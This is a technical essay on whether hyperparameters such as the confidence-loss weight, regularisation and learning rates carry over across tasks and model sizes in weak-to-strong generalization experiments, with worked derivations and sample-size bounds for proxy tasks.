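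The calculation leaves out how filtering changes the mix of questions. Shi and colleagues found that as the filter became stricter, the average difficulty of the remaining problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share of counting and probability problems fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. The best threshold therefore also depends on how hard the test questions are, which helps explain why thresholds transferred so poorly from GSM8K to the harder MATH.

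Discarding a fixed share of the examples can be wasteful when the weak labels are good. EleutherAI dropped the 10% of examples on which a simple probe disagreed most with the weak labels, and the students did worse than with plain training. If the weak labels are 95% accurate, at least half of the dropped examples must have had correct labels. In another experiment, EleutherAI trained only on examples the student was unsure about, with the cut-off at the median confidence of the weak labels. That cut-off adapts to each task without ground truth, but the method did not convincingly improve on plain training.

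A better rule might use the supervisor's stated probabilities. Burns and colleagues found that these were usually well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time. An experimenter could then estimate the accuracy of the labels above each cut-off and choose the cut-off that maximizes *q*(2*a_q* − 1)². They could use proxy tasks to test whether the rule works and whether it should filter more or less than the formula suggests.

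### Probe layer and probe regularisation

A probe's main settings are the layer of the strong model it uses and the strength of its regularisation. EleutherAI swept these settings across its datasets, and the sweep is the replication's most direct evidence on transfer. It covered two kinds of probe. Logistic regression has an L2 penalty, which keeps the probe's weights small. *k*-nearest neighbours labels each example with the average weak label of the *k* most similar examples, and a larger *k* smooths out more noise.

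The results were fairly consistent:

- For logistic regression, a penalty of about 0.01 was best on the datasets where the probe worked at all.
- For nearest neighbours, most datasets got steadily worse as *k* rose, but some kept improving above the default of 50.
- Activations from the middle of the network did slightly better than those from early or late layers. The default was layer 16 of 32.

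EleutherAI found no combination of probe settings obviously better than its defaults, so an experimenter who tuned on some of these datasets would probably have chosen similar values on the others. But the probes may not be worth using even if their settings carry over, because they did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on many datasets, occasionally with extremely low PGRs.

The agreement may partly reflect how similar the experiments were. They all used the same strong model and the same weak model, so the useful activations could easily be in the same layers each time. The best penalty and *k* should depend on how noisy the labels are, and a wider range of supervisors would have tested that better.

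### When a rule beats a value

Ridge regression, a method that fits a line or curve with an L2 penalty, is simple enough to show exactly what happens when the noise changes. Suppose the student must learn one number, β, from *n* weak labels. Each label *y_i* is β plus random noise with variance σ². Across tasks, β itself varies around 0 with variance τ², which is called the prior variance. The student chooses the estimate *b* that minimises

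$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - b)^2 + \lambda b^2 \quad\text{which gives}\quad b = \frac{\sum_i y_i}{n+\lambda}$$

The penalty λ pulls the estimate towards 0. With a larger penalty the student relies less on the labels and more on its starting assumption. The expected squared error is

$$E(\lambda) = \frac{\lambda^2\tau^2 + n\sigma^2}{(n+\lambda)^2}$$

where the first term in the numerator comes from pulling the estimate too far towards 0 and the second from the noise. The slope of this function is proportional to λτ² − σ², so the error is smallest when

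$$\lambda^* = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

Suppose τ² is 1 on every task. On the proxy task the noise variance is 0.5, so tuning there gives a penalty of 0.5. On the held-out task the noise variance is 2, so the best penalty is 2, four times the frozen value. With four labels, the expected error is 0.41 with the frozen penalty and 0.33 with the best one. With 100 labels, the errors are 0.0198 and 0.0196, so the mistake hardly matters.

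A frozen rule would do better. The experimenter can estimate σ² without ground truth, from the spread of the weak labels around their own average, and can learn τ² from the proxy tasks. The rule is to divide this spread by τ², which gives about 0.5 on the first task and about 2 on the second.

Real models have many parameters, so labels can be scarce even in a large dataset. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse ridge regression with *d* inputs and *n* examples. Their loss uses the average error instead of the total, and the best penalty for a supervisor trained on noisy true labels is σ²*d*/*n*. This is the same ratio with τ² = 1/*d*, divided by *n*. A penalty fixed on this scale would be wrong whenever the amount of data changed, even if the noise stayed the same.

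They also show that the best penalty for the student depends on how the supervisor was trained. If the supervisor's penalty is at or above its best value, a student that uses ordinary ridge regression cannot beat the supervisor. If the supervisor's penalty is too small, the student can do better by adding the regularisation that the supervisor lacked. Any sufficiently small penalty works when the student has more examples than input variables. When it has fewer, the penalty must fall between a lower and an upper limit, and sometimes no value works. An experimenter should therefore train the supervisor in the same way on the proxy and held-out tasks, since a better-tuned supervisor on the held-out task could make the student's frozen penalty harmful.

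*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) likewise finds that proper regularisation matters. In its mathematical model, the student's error can fall faster with scale than the supervisor's. It is less clear that this holds for large language models. Burns and colleagues gained little from stronger regularisation. They suggest that it may matter more for students that can copy their supervisor's labels well, which theirs could not.

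### Why systematic errors defeat the rule

The ridge rule works because random errors leave a visible trace: the labels scatter more. Systematic errors need not. Suppose that every label on a third task also contains the same error *e*, and that across tasks this error varies around 0 with variance ω², independently of β. The expected error of the student becomes

$$E(\lambda) = \frac{\lambda^2\tau^2 + n^2\omega^2 + n\sigma^2}{(n+\lambda)^2} \quad\text{and the best penalty is}\quad \lambda^* = \frac{\sigma^2 + n\omega^2}{\tau^2}$$

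The labels now scatter around β + *e* as much as they would have around β, so the rule measures the same spread and computes the same penalty. If σ² and ω² are both 0.5, τ² is 1 and there are 100 labels, the rule sets the penalty to 0.5 when the best value is 50.5. This raises the student's expected error from 0.34 to 0.50. More labels don't solve the problem, because they only bring the student's estimate closer to β + *e* instead of β. The best penalty therefore grows with *n*.

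The experimenter could estimate ω² on the proxy tasks, where ground truth makes the supervisor's systematic errors measurable, and include the estimate in the rule. This is the advantage of proxy tasks over methods that use only the weak labels. But the estimate carries over only if the supervisor's systematic errors are about as large on the held-out task, and the experimenter can't confirm that from the held-out labels.

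*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves a more general result of this kind for students that learn linearly from their labels. Adding any function to the truth and subtracting it from the supervisor's errors leaves the weak labels unchanged. The paper constructs two situations with the same inputs, weak labels and trained student. The student's squared error is 3 lower than its supervisor's in one situation and 1 higher in the other. No procedure that uses only the inputs and weak labels can distinguish them, even with unlimited data.

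The paper is about choosing which supervisors to learn from, but the same obstacle applies to a rule that decides how closely to follow one supervisor. Knowing how accurate the supervisors are isn't enough either. In another of the paper's examples, the supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 or 6 depending on whether the student can represent the largest part of their mistakes. So the experimenter needs some true labels for the task or outside knowledge about the supervisor. Proxy tasks can provide such knowledge only by analogy.

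### Evidence from Atari games

A much larger study of how settings transfer comes from reinforcement learning. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues, 2024) trained two game-playing agents on 26 Atari games. It varied 12 hyperparameters and used five random seeds per configuration, for about 108,000 runs.

To summarise the results, they ranked each hyperparameter's values within each game. For every value, they divided the difference between its highest and lowest rank across games by the largest difference possible. The average over values is the hyperparameter's inconsistency score. A score of 0 means the ranking never changes. If three batch sizes rank 1, 2, 3 in one game and 3, 2, 1 in another, the differences are 2, 0 and 2, so the score is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67.

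The best settings mostly carried over from one agent to the other, but mostly did not when the agents got 100 times as much training. They were least consistent across games. For batch size, the ranking in Kangaroo was the reverse of the ranking in Gopher. Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude that no single set of values will do well everywhere, and they criticise the common practice of tuning on three to five games and testing on the rest.

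However, the comparison between games exaggerates the problem. The score is based on the highest and lowest ranks, which are taken over 26 games but only two agents and two amounts of training. If four values were ranked at random, the expected score would be about 0.42 for two rankings and almost 1 for 26. The score also doesn't measure how much performance is lost when the ranking changes, which may be a great deal or almost nothing. Transfer regret would measure this, and it can be calculated from the same runs.

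There is also reason to expect settings to carry over more consistently in weak-to-strong experiments. A game-playing agent collects its own data, so its training examples change as it learns, and Obando-Ceron and colleagues suspect that this causes some of the inconsistency. A weak-to-strong student usually learns from a fixed set of labels. The finding about the amount of training is more worrying, because it involves the same games and agents. It suggests that proxy and held-out tasks should have training sets of similar size, or be cut to the same size before tuning.

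A single setting can still be useful for comparing methods even if it isn't the best for every task. Patterson and colleagues used one setting across 28 simulated control tasks to compare two ways of adding random exploration to an algorithm. They found with high confidence that the choice between them made no meaningful difference.

### Evidence from image domains

Domain generalization research directly estimates how much performance drops when settings are chosen on other domains. Leave-one-domain-out selection holds out each training domain in turn for validation, then applies the best setting to the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that this assumes the training and test domains come from the same population of domains. Tuning on proxy tasks makes the same assumption about tasks.

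Their results make it possible to calculate the regret of plain training on each dataset, as the difference between oracle selection and leave-one-domain-out selection.

| Dataset | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 34.2% | 58.5% | 24.3 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 46.2% | 52.7% | 6.5 |
| PACS (photographs, cartoons, art, sketches) | 83.3% | 87.1% | 3.8 |
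| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 76.8% | 77.8% | 1.0 |
| DomainNet (six styles of image) | 40.8% | 41.6% | 0.8 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0% | 98.1% | 0.1 |
| Office-Home (household objects) | 67.3% | 67.1% | −0.2 |

On four of the seven datasets, choosing settings on other domains lowered the score by one point or less. Regret was slightly negative on Office-Home because oracle selection did not extend to checkpoints and the scores are noisy.

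More sensitive methods can do much worse. *MMD* penalises differences between a model's internal representations of the training domains. *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts are Domain Generalizable Learners* (2022) lists its accuracy on DomainNet as 39.4% when researchers tuned it on pooled validation examples, but 23.4% (±9.4 points) with leave-one-domain-out selection. For plain training, the two figures were 41.2% and 40.6%. The large uncertainty for MMD suggests that some searches settled on a very poor value. The paper adds that researchers rarely use leave-one-domain-out selection because it requires so many experiments.

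Researchers in this field have also proposed tuning on a separate dataset with several domains of its own, which is even closer to using proxy tasks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention this idea and caution that it depends on how closely the datasets are related. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* chose its validation domain with this in mind. In experiments where the researchers planted a misleading pattern in the data, they set the pattern's strength in the validation domain between its strengths in the training and test domains.

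Colored MNIST shows what can happen without such a precaution. A digit's colour predicts its label well in the training domains, but the relation is reversed in the hardest test domain. Settings that help a model exploit colour therefore score best during tuning and worst in the test, which is how plain training ended up with 34.2% accuracy on a task where guessing gives 50%. A weak supervisor could cause the same problem if following its confident answers helps a student on the proxy tasks but those answers are the ones most often wrong on the held-out task.

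## Which settings carry over from small models to large ones?

Tuning on proxy tasks takes many training runs, so experimenters often want to tune on small models and apply the result to a large one. This works fairly well for the learning rate when the training labels are correct. It is riskier for α, the weight on the student's own predictions in the confidence loss, because this loss can harm a small student and greatly help a large one.

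### Student size and the gap to the supervisor

A weak-to-strong experiment has two scale variables, the size of the student and the gap between student and supervisor. The best value for a setting may depend on either. Moving to a larger student while keeping the same supervisor changes both.

Suppose an experimenter has four models with relative sizes of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and holds out the largest.

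| Supervisor | Student | Gap | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | Tuning |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | Tuning |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | Tuning |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | Test of a new student size |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 | Test of a new student size |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Test of a new student size and a new gap |

The best α depends on the gap if it changes with the supervisor for the student of size 100, and it depends on size if it differs between the two tuning pairs with a gap of 10. The best-known result of Burns and colleagues, with the smallest supervisor and GPT-4 as the student, corresponds to the last row. Both the student and the gap were larger than in any pair used for tuning.

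The effect of scale also differs between tasks. Burns and colleagues found that, with plain training and a fixed supervisor, PGR rose with student size on the NLP tasks but fell on chess puzzles. The best stopping time depends on the gap between supervisor and student, since students' accuracy peaked early mainly when that gap was large. Someone who tuned the number of epochs on closely matched models would therefore train too long when the gap is large.

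Changing only the supervisor can change the result. Pawelczyk and colleagues trained both supervisor and student to resist deliberately altered inputs. Students with 410 million and 1 billion parameters became more robust than a supervisor with 14 million parameters, but did not show the expected improvement over one with 70 million.

### Choosing α on small students

Burns and colleagues set the maximum α to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest, although they did not tune on GPT-4. The confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training for small students, so an experimenter who tuned α only on those students would probably choose 0, which is plain training. With GPT-4 and the smallest supervisor, that choice would recover about 25% of the gap instead of nearly 80%. The transfer regret would be about 55 points of PGR, or more if some other α works better than 0.75.

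The loss helps only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with its supervisor. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right when they disagree. If they disagree on a share *D* of the questions and the student's accuracy is higher by Δ, the student is right in this share of the disagreements:

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\Delta}{2D}$$

Suppose a small student is 2 points more accurate than its supervisor and disagrees with it on 20% of questions. The student is right in 55% of those disagreements, so reinforcing its answers gains little. A large student that is 15 points more accurate than its supervisor and disagrees with it on 25% of questions is right in 80% of the disagreements.

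The size of α determines how far the student can overrule the supervisor. If the student's hardened prediction is "yes", the blended training target stays above 0.5 only when the supervisor's probability of "yes" satisfies

$$f_w(x) > \frac{0.5-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

At an α of 0.1, the target favors the student's "yes" only if the supervisor's probability of "yes" is above 0.44, so the supervisor must either agree or be close to 0.5. At an α of 0.5, the target favors "yes" unless the supervisor's probability is 0, which makes the target exactly 0.5. At 0.75, the target is always at least 0.75. Burns and colleagues used 0.5 and 0.75, so once α reaches its maximum, the student's answer can override almost any weak label.

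Other researchers with smaller models chose much lower values. Pawelczyk and colleagues used 0.1 for a student with 410 million parameters, which fits the trend with size, but their task was also different. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) uses 0.2 because its small batches make the loss less stable, and it reports a slight benefit. Batch size could complicate the move to larger students, since limited memory often forces experimenters to use smaller batches for them.

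The rule used by Burns and colleagues depends only on student size. A GPT-4 student gets an α of 0.75 whether its supervisor is tiny or almost as capable as GPT-4. But they found that the loss could help little or even hurt when the gap between supervisor and student was small, so a rule based on that gap might work better. EleutherAI's small average benefit with an 8-billion-parameter student fits this pattern.

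An experimenter who can run only small students should at least pair them with the smallest available supervisor, to make the gap between them as wide as possible. Tuning α with the strong student itself is safer. The protocol allows this because it restricts use of the held-out tasks' labels, not use of the large model.

### Why the best learning rate changes with width

The theory of how settings carry over is better developed for the learning rate. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) introduces *maximal update parametrization* (μP), a way of setting up a network so that the best learning rate stays nearly the same as the network gets wider. Width is the number of values each layer passes to the next.

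Under standard scaling, the best rate changes for the following reasons:

1. Each value in a layer is a weighted sum of the *n* values in the layer below. Before training, the weights are random and the terms partly cancel, so the sum grows only with √*n*. Standard initialisation offsets this growth by making the weights smaller in wider networks.
2. A training step changes all the weights in a coordinated way. The resulting changes in the terms add up instead of cancelling, so their combined effect grows with *n*.
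3. At the same learning rate, each step therefore changes a wider network more. If the network is wide enough, training becomes unstable.
4. Lowering the rate for the whole network isn't a full solution. Some parts, such as the word embeddings (the vectors that represent each word), don't add up *n* terms. Their updates were already the right size and now become too small.

The paper illustrates this with a network that has one input, one output and *n* values in between. Its output is $f(x) = V^\top U x$, where *U* holds the input weights and *V* the output weights. Let θ be a number that depends on the training example but does not grow with *n*. After one step of plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 1, the output is

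$$f(x) = (V + \theta U)^\top (U + \theta V)\,x$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives a term $\theta\,U^\top U$ from training the output weights and a term $\theta\,V^\top V$ from training the input weights. Under standard initialisation, $U^\top U$ is about *n* and $V^\top V$ is about 1, so at a width of 1,000 the two terms are about 1,000θ and θ. Dividing the learning rate by 1,000 reduces the first term to about θ but the second to about θ/1,000, so the network learns almost nothing through its input weights.

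μP gives each layer its own scaling. In this example, the output weights start smaller and get a learning rate of 1/*n*, while the input weights get a rate of *n*. Both terms are then about θ at any width. For large language models, which developers usually train with an algorithm called Adam, the rates for the hidden and output layers fall in proportion to width and the rate for the embeddings stays fixed. μP also changes the scaling of the attention mechanism. The experimenter tunes one overall rate on a narrow model and copies it to a wide one.

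### What μP does and does not carry over

*Tensor Programs V* divides settings as follows:

| Group | Settings |
|---|---|
| Carry over to a larger model | Learning rate and its schedule, momentum, scale of the initial weights, multipliers on layers |
| Do not carry over | Dropout, weight decay and other regularisation |
| Can differ between the two models, by theory and experiment | Width |
| Can differ between the two models, by experiment only | Depth, batch size, training time, text length |

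The amount of regularisation a model needs depends on the amount of data as well as model size, so a method that adjusts only for size cannot set it correctly. Burns and colleagues describe the confidence loss, which α controls, as extra regularisation toward what the student already knows, so there is no reason to expect α to carry over, even with μP.

In the largest test, the researchers tuned a 40-million-parameter model and used its settings to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, 168 times as many. The search took 7% as much compute as training the large model. The large model outperformed the original 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and was comparable to the 13-billion-parameter version. Better tuning may not explain the whole gain, because the new model also used a different form of attention and more precise arithmetic than the original. A smaller experiment on German-to-English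 translation isolates the effect of μP more clearly. Settings copied from a model a quarter as wide made training diverge under standard scaling, but under μP they matched or beat settings tuned directly on the larger model.

These models trained from scratch on true targets, such as the actual next word in a text. The paper warns that the method may not be enough for fine-tuning on small datasets or for transferring settings to different data. It also suggests training for at least about 5,000 steps, far more than the roughly 940 that the student in the earlier example took over three epochs. An experimenter who starts from a pretrained model also cannot choose its initial weights.

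Later work supports copying the learning rate but questions the explanation. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) found that μP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of language-model training. After that, weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, keeps the updates consistent across widths. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) found that changing only the embedding layer's learning rate lets the learning rate carry over under standard scaling about as well as under μP. This suggests that the underpowered embeddings described above cause much of the problem.

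The learning rate also carries over only within limits. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), a rate tuned at width 256 was nearly optimal up to width 2,048, but the paper recommends checking for further drift when width changes by more than a factor of 10. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) finds that longer runs need smaller rates even with μP. It recommends scaling the rate with the inverse cube root of training length, so a run eight times as long would need half the rate.

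### Learning rates in fine-tuning

Many newer fine-tuning studies use *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a pair of small matrices alongside each large one. The *rank* sets the size of the added matrices. LoRA needs far fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compares learning rates for 14 Llama and Qwen models on a set of instructions and responses. The best rate for LoRA was about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and it changed by less than a factor of 2 between ranks of 4 and 512. Preliminary results suggest that for very short runs, perhaps 100 steps or fewer, the best LoRA rate is about 15 times the best rate for full fine-tuning.

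In Thinking Machines' *Supervised Learning Hyperparameters*, a guide for users of its training service, the company turns such results into a frozen rule for a model of width *H*:

$$\text{LoRA learning rate} = 0.0005 \times \left(\frac{2000}{H}\right)^{p}$$

The exponent *p* is 0.0775 for Qwen models and 0.781 for Llama models. As width rises from 2,048 to 8,192, the recommended learning rate falls from about 0.00050 to 0.00045 for Qwen and from about 0.00049 to 0.00017 for Llama. Using the Qwen exponent for a Llama model of width 8,192 would give 2.7 times the recommended rate. Thinking Machines reports that its formula gave a loss within 0.5% of the best loss from a full search, across varied datasets, batch sizes and ranks.

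In a larger sweep, the best learning rate changed even less with model size. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on four commercial datasets. The best LoRA learning rate was 0.001 throughout. Using it everywhere, instead of tuning the rate for each case, raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats. An increase of 0.01 nats is equivalent to lowering the probability of each correct token (a word or part of a word) by about 1%.

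The flat trend partly reflects a coarse grid, on which each rate was about three times the previous one. The largest Llama model is roughly twice as wide as the smallest, and the Thinking Machines formula predicts that the best rate would fall by a factor of 1.7 between them, which is less than one step of the grid. The coarse grid may also help explain why O'Neill and colleagues found LoRA's best rate to be 33 times that of full fine-tuning, while Thinking Machines found it to be 10 times. One step on the grid would have changed 33 to 10 or 100. The small loss from using one rate is still good evidence that LoRA tolerates errors of this size.

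The rate also worked on a larger model of a different design, a mixture-of-experts model that has 30 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token. O'Neill and colleagues found that it was the best rate on the grid in 13 of 16 combinations of dataset and batch size. Too high a rate was riskier for large models. At 0.003, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model did not improve on its pretrained state in any of its 16 runs, while the smallest models usually did. An experimenter who tunes on small models should therefore avoid rates near the highest at which those models still improve.

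The best rate also depends on how LoRA starts training. One of its two matrices starts at zero and the other with random values. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, derive how the best rate should change for each choice:

| Matrix with random initial values | Multiplier on the update | Change in best rate if width quadruples | Change in best rate if rank quadruples |
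|---|---|---|---|
| The one applied first | Constant | Halves | Halves |
| The one applied first | 1/rank | Halves | None |
| The one applied second | Constant | Falls to a quarter | None |

Full fine-tuning follows the same width rule as the last row. In their experiments, the best learning rate for LoRA set up this way was close to the best rate for full fine-tuning on most models, so an experimenter could tune the rate with LoRA and reuse it for full fine-tuning. The experiments varied the rank within each model, so they support the rank rules more directly than the width rules.

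Tuning on a version of the large model that takes less compute to train could be especially useful in weak-to-strong work, because it leaves student size and the gap unchanged. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) goes further by applying LoRA only to a model's last block, one of the repeated units that make up the network. For a common low-precision number format, dividing the best learning rate for that block by the square root of the number of blocks gives the best rate for training the full model. A 16-block model would therefore need a quarter of the rate found on its last block.

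Experimenters should tune the learning rate before looking for trends in anything else. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) studies students that pick up a trait, such as a fondness for cats, from another model's outputs. With one learning rate for all ranks, transfer appeared strongest at intermediate ranks. When the researchers tuned the rate at each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks and weakened steadily as rank increased. A comparison of α across student sizes could similarly produce a false trend if the shared learning rate suited some sizes better than others. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) also recommends tuning the learning rate first and leaving the batch size fixed when compute is limited.

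### Freezing a trend instead of a value

When the best setting changes predictably with model size, the experimenter can hold that trend fixed instead of a single value. For example, they could tune the learning rate for students of three widths on proxy tasks, then use the trend to choose the rate for a fourth width.

| Width | Best learning rate |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.0004 |
| 2,048 | 0.0002 |
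| 4,096 | 0.0001 |
| 8,192 | 0.00005 (predicted) |

The best learning rate halves each time the width doubles, so the frozen rule is 0.0004 × 1,024 / width. At width 8,192 the rule gives 0.00005, so reusing 0.0001 would double the learning rate. Chen, Villar and Hayou found that, with some LoRA setups, doubling the best learning rate could make results much worse or cause training to diverge.

A trend is also sensitive to noise. Suppose the experimenter tests learning rates that differ by a factor of 2, and an unlucky run makes 0.0002 look best at width 4,096. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the three points would then predict about 0.00013 at width 8,192, more than 2.5 times the original prediction. Running several seeds at the largest tuning size helps most, because that point has the greatest influence on the prediction.

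Even a well-measured trend may not stay linear at larger scales. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) finds that the best learning rate for large models trained on a lot of data is higher than a straight line fitted at smaller scales predicts. In the example, 0.00005 could be too low. Testing the rule on one intermediate size left out of the fit would help detect this.

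Extrapolating α needs extra care because it cannot exceed 1. If the best values for three student sizes were 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, a straight line would predict 1 for the next size, which would give the weak labels no weight. It makes more sense to extrapolate that weight, 1 − α, by a constant ratio. If it halved from 0.5 to 0.25 between two sizes, the next value would be 0.125, which makes α 0.875.

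### Do the trends hold when the labels are wrong?

The learning-rate studies provide little evidence about weak labels. O'Neill and colleagues avoided label errors by generating and revising each training example until it passed the task's own evaluation. With such data, a learning rate that gives a lower loss usually gives a better model, but with weak labels, the student with the lowest loss may be the one that best copies its supervisor's mistakes.

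Systematic errors could change the slope of a trend as well as its level. In the earlier ridge regression example, the best penalty grew with the number of labels only when the labels shared an error. A trend measured on clean or randomly corrupted data would not show this growth.

Existing weak-to-strong results don't settle which way the best settings should move as models get larger. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors, which suggests they can safely train for longer. But accuracy was also more likely to peak early when the gap between student and supervisor was large, which suggests stopping sooner. In *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 70-million-parameter model supervised students with 160 million to 1 billion parameters. Training for more epochs moved the students' accuracy toward the supervisor's,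 even when the student was about 14 times larger.

The confidence loss's success on GPT-4 is still the best direct evidence that weak-to-strong settings can carry over to a larger model. Burns and colleagues did not publish a search over α at that size, so it is unknown how much better the results would have been with the best α. Anthropic's tests on models up to 4.7 times larger had no weak supervisor, and in its trial on Claude Sonnet 4, it tested a method without sweeping the settings.

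A more informative experiment would train students of several sizes on the same weak labels, with a full grid of learning rates and values of α at each size. Researchers would record which settings give the highest accuracy against the weak labels and which against ground truth. They would then repeat the experiment with a second supervisor to separate the effect of student size from that of the gap between student and supervisor. If the two sets of best settings changed with size in the same way, researchers could measure the trend without ground truth and use proxy tasks only to correct the offset between the sets. Otherwise, they would have to measure the whole trend on proxy tasks, and it would be reliable only where the supervisor made similar errors on the proxy and held-out tasks.

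## How many proxy tasks are needed before the result can be trusted?

An experimenter who tunes α on one task with 10,000 questions learns precisely which α is best for that task, but almost nothing about whether it suits another task. The unit of sampling for measuring transfer is the task, so the 10,000 questions count as one observation.

Researchers who compare optimisation algorithms on collections of problems face the same issue. Campelo and Wanner (2019), in *Sample size calculations for the experimental comparison of multiple algorithms*, argue that the effective sample size is the number of problems, not the number of runs. Counting repeated runs as new problems, which is called pseudoreplication, can make a test's true confidence level arbitrarily lower than the stated one.

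Suppose one setting beats another by an amount that varies between tasks with standard deviation τ. The experimenter measures this advantage on *T* tasks with *m* questions each, and the difference on a single question has standard deviation σ. The standard error of the average advantage is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Tm}}$$

More questions reduce only the second term. If τ is 5 points and exactly one of the two students is right on a quarter of the questions, σ is about 50 points. The same 10,000 questions then give very different precision:

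| Tasks | Questions per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.7 points |
| 100 | 100 | 0.7 points |

Extra random seeds have the same limitation as extra questions. Campelo and Wanner cite a result by Mauro Birattari that a fixed number of runs gives the most accurate estimate when spread over as many problems as possible, even if each problem gets only one run. In weak-to-strong work, a new task requires a labelled dataset and a weak supervisor, so an extra seed may be easier to add. But extra seeds help little once the noise between runs is small compared with the differences between tasks.

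### A guarantee that holds for any population of tasks

Let μ(θ) be the average score of setting θ over the whole population of tasks, and let $\bar s(\theta)$ be its average over *T* proxies drawn independently from that population. If scores lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error for any one setting:

$$P\big(|\bar s(\theta) - \mu(\theta)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2T\varepsilon^2}$$

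With *H* settings, the chance that at least one of them is off by ε is at most *H* times as large. This step is called the union bound. Setting the total equal to δ and solving for ε gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2H/\delta)}{2T}}$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, all *H* proxy averages are within ε of their true values. The setting with the best proxy average is then at most 2ε worse than the best setting in the grid, because its own average may be up to ε too high and the best setting's average up to ε too low. For 20 settings and 95% confidence, the figures are as follows.

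| Proxy tasks | Error ε | Largest shortfall, 2ε |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.65 | 1.29 |
| 22 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 335 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1,337 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

With eight proxies, the bound limits the shortfall only to 1.29, which guarantees nothing on a scale from 0 to 1. The size of the grid matters much less than the number of tasks. Searching 2,000 settings instead of 20 only raises the number of tasks needed for an error of 0.1 from 335 to 565.

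The bound applies to accuracy but not to PGR, which can fall far below 0. On balanced yes-or-no tasks, accuracy usually stays between 0.5 and 1. If it always stays in that range, every error in the table halves, and reaching an error of 0.1 requires 84 tasks.

### Why real settings may need far fewer tasks

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which a setting scores 0 on half of the tasks and 1 on the other half. Real accuracies vary less, and a hard task usually lowers every setting's score. The experimenter can cancel out that shared difficulty by using only the differences between settings' scores on the same task.

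Bernstein's inequality takes this smaller variation into account. Let σ now be the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between a setting and the best one, and let *M* be the furthest that this difference can stray from its average. The chosen setting is less than ε worse than the best, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

$$T \ge \frac{2\sigma^2 + \tfrac{2}{3}M\varepsilon}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{H-1}{\delta}$$

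With 20 settings, a σ of 0.05 and an *M* of 0.2, coming within 0.1 of the best setting takes 11 proxy tasks instead of 1,337, and coming within 0.05 takes 28.

The saving shrinks if some settings occasionally collapse, as α = 0.75 did on task C in the invented example. With σ = 0.2 and *M* = 0.8, coming within 0.1 takes 80 tasks. The experimenter also has to know σ and *M*, which are hard to estimate from a few proxies. If a setting collapses on one task in ten, there is a 43% chance that eight proxies include no collapse.

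When two settings are nearly equal, choosing the worse one is a common mistake but loses little performance. Suppose one setting is better by 2 points on average, and the difference varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points. A comparison on eight proxy tasks will identify the better setting only about 71% of the time, but the other setting scores just 2 points lower on average.

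### What the theory of tuning across problems adds

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011) analyses a learner that faces a stream of related tasks drawn from an *environment*, a probability distribution over tasks. The learner uses a sample of tasks to choose a *hypothesis space*, the set of solutions it will consider on every later task. A frozen hyperparameter plays a similar role. For example, a strong penalty rules out some solutions a student could otherwise reach.

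Baxter proves that a hypothesis space that does well on enough sampled tasks will probably do well on new tasks from the same environment. The learner needs both enough tasks and enough examples of each, and neither can replace the other. The theorem's constants are too large for planning, though. For 20 hypothesis spaces, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 207,000 tasks. The theorem is useful for showing what the required number of tasks depends on.

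Baxter also points out that a good average limits how common very bad results can be, though it does not rule them out. The argument uses Markov's inequality, and it applies to transfer regret too because regret against the best setting in the grid is never negative. If the average regret over the population of tasks is 5 points, at most a quarter of tasks can have a regret of 20 points or more.

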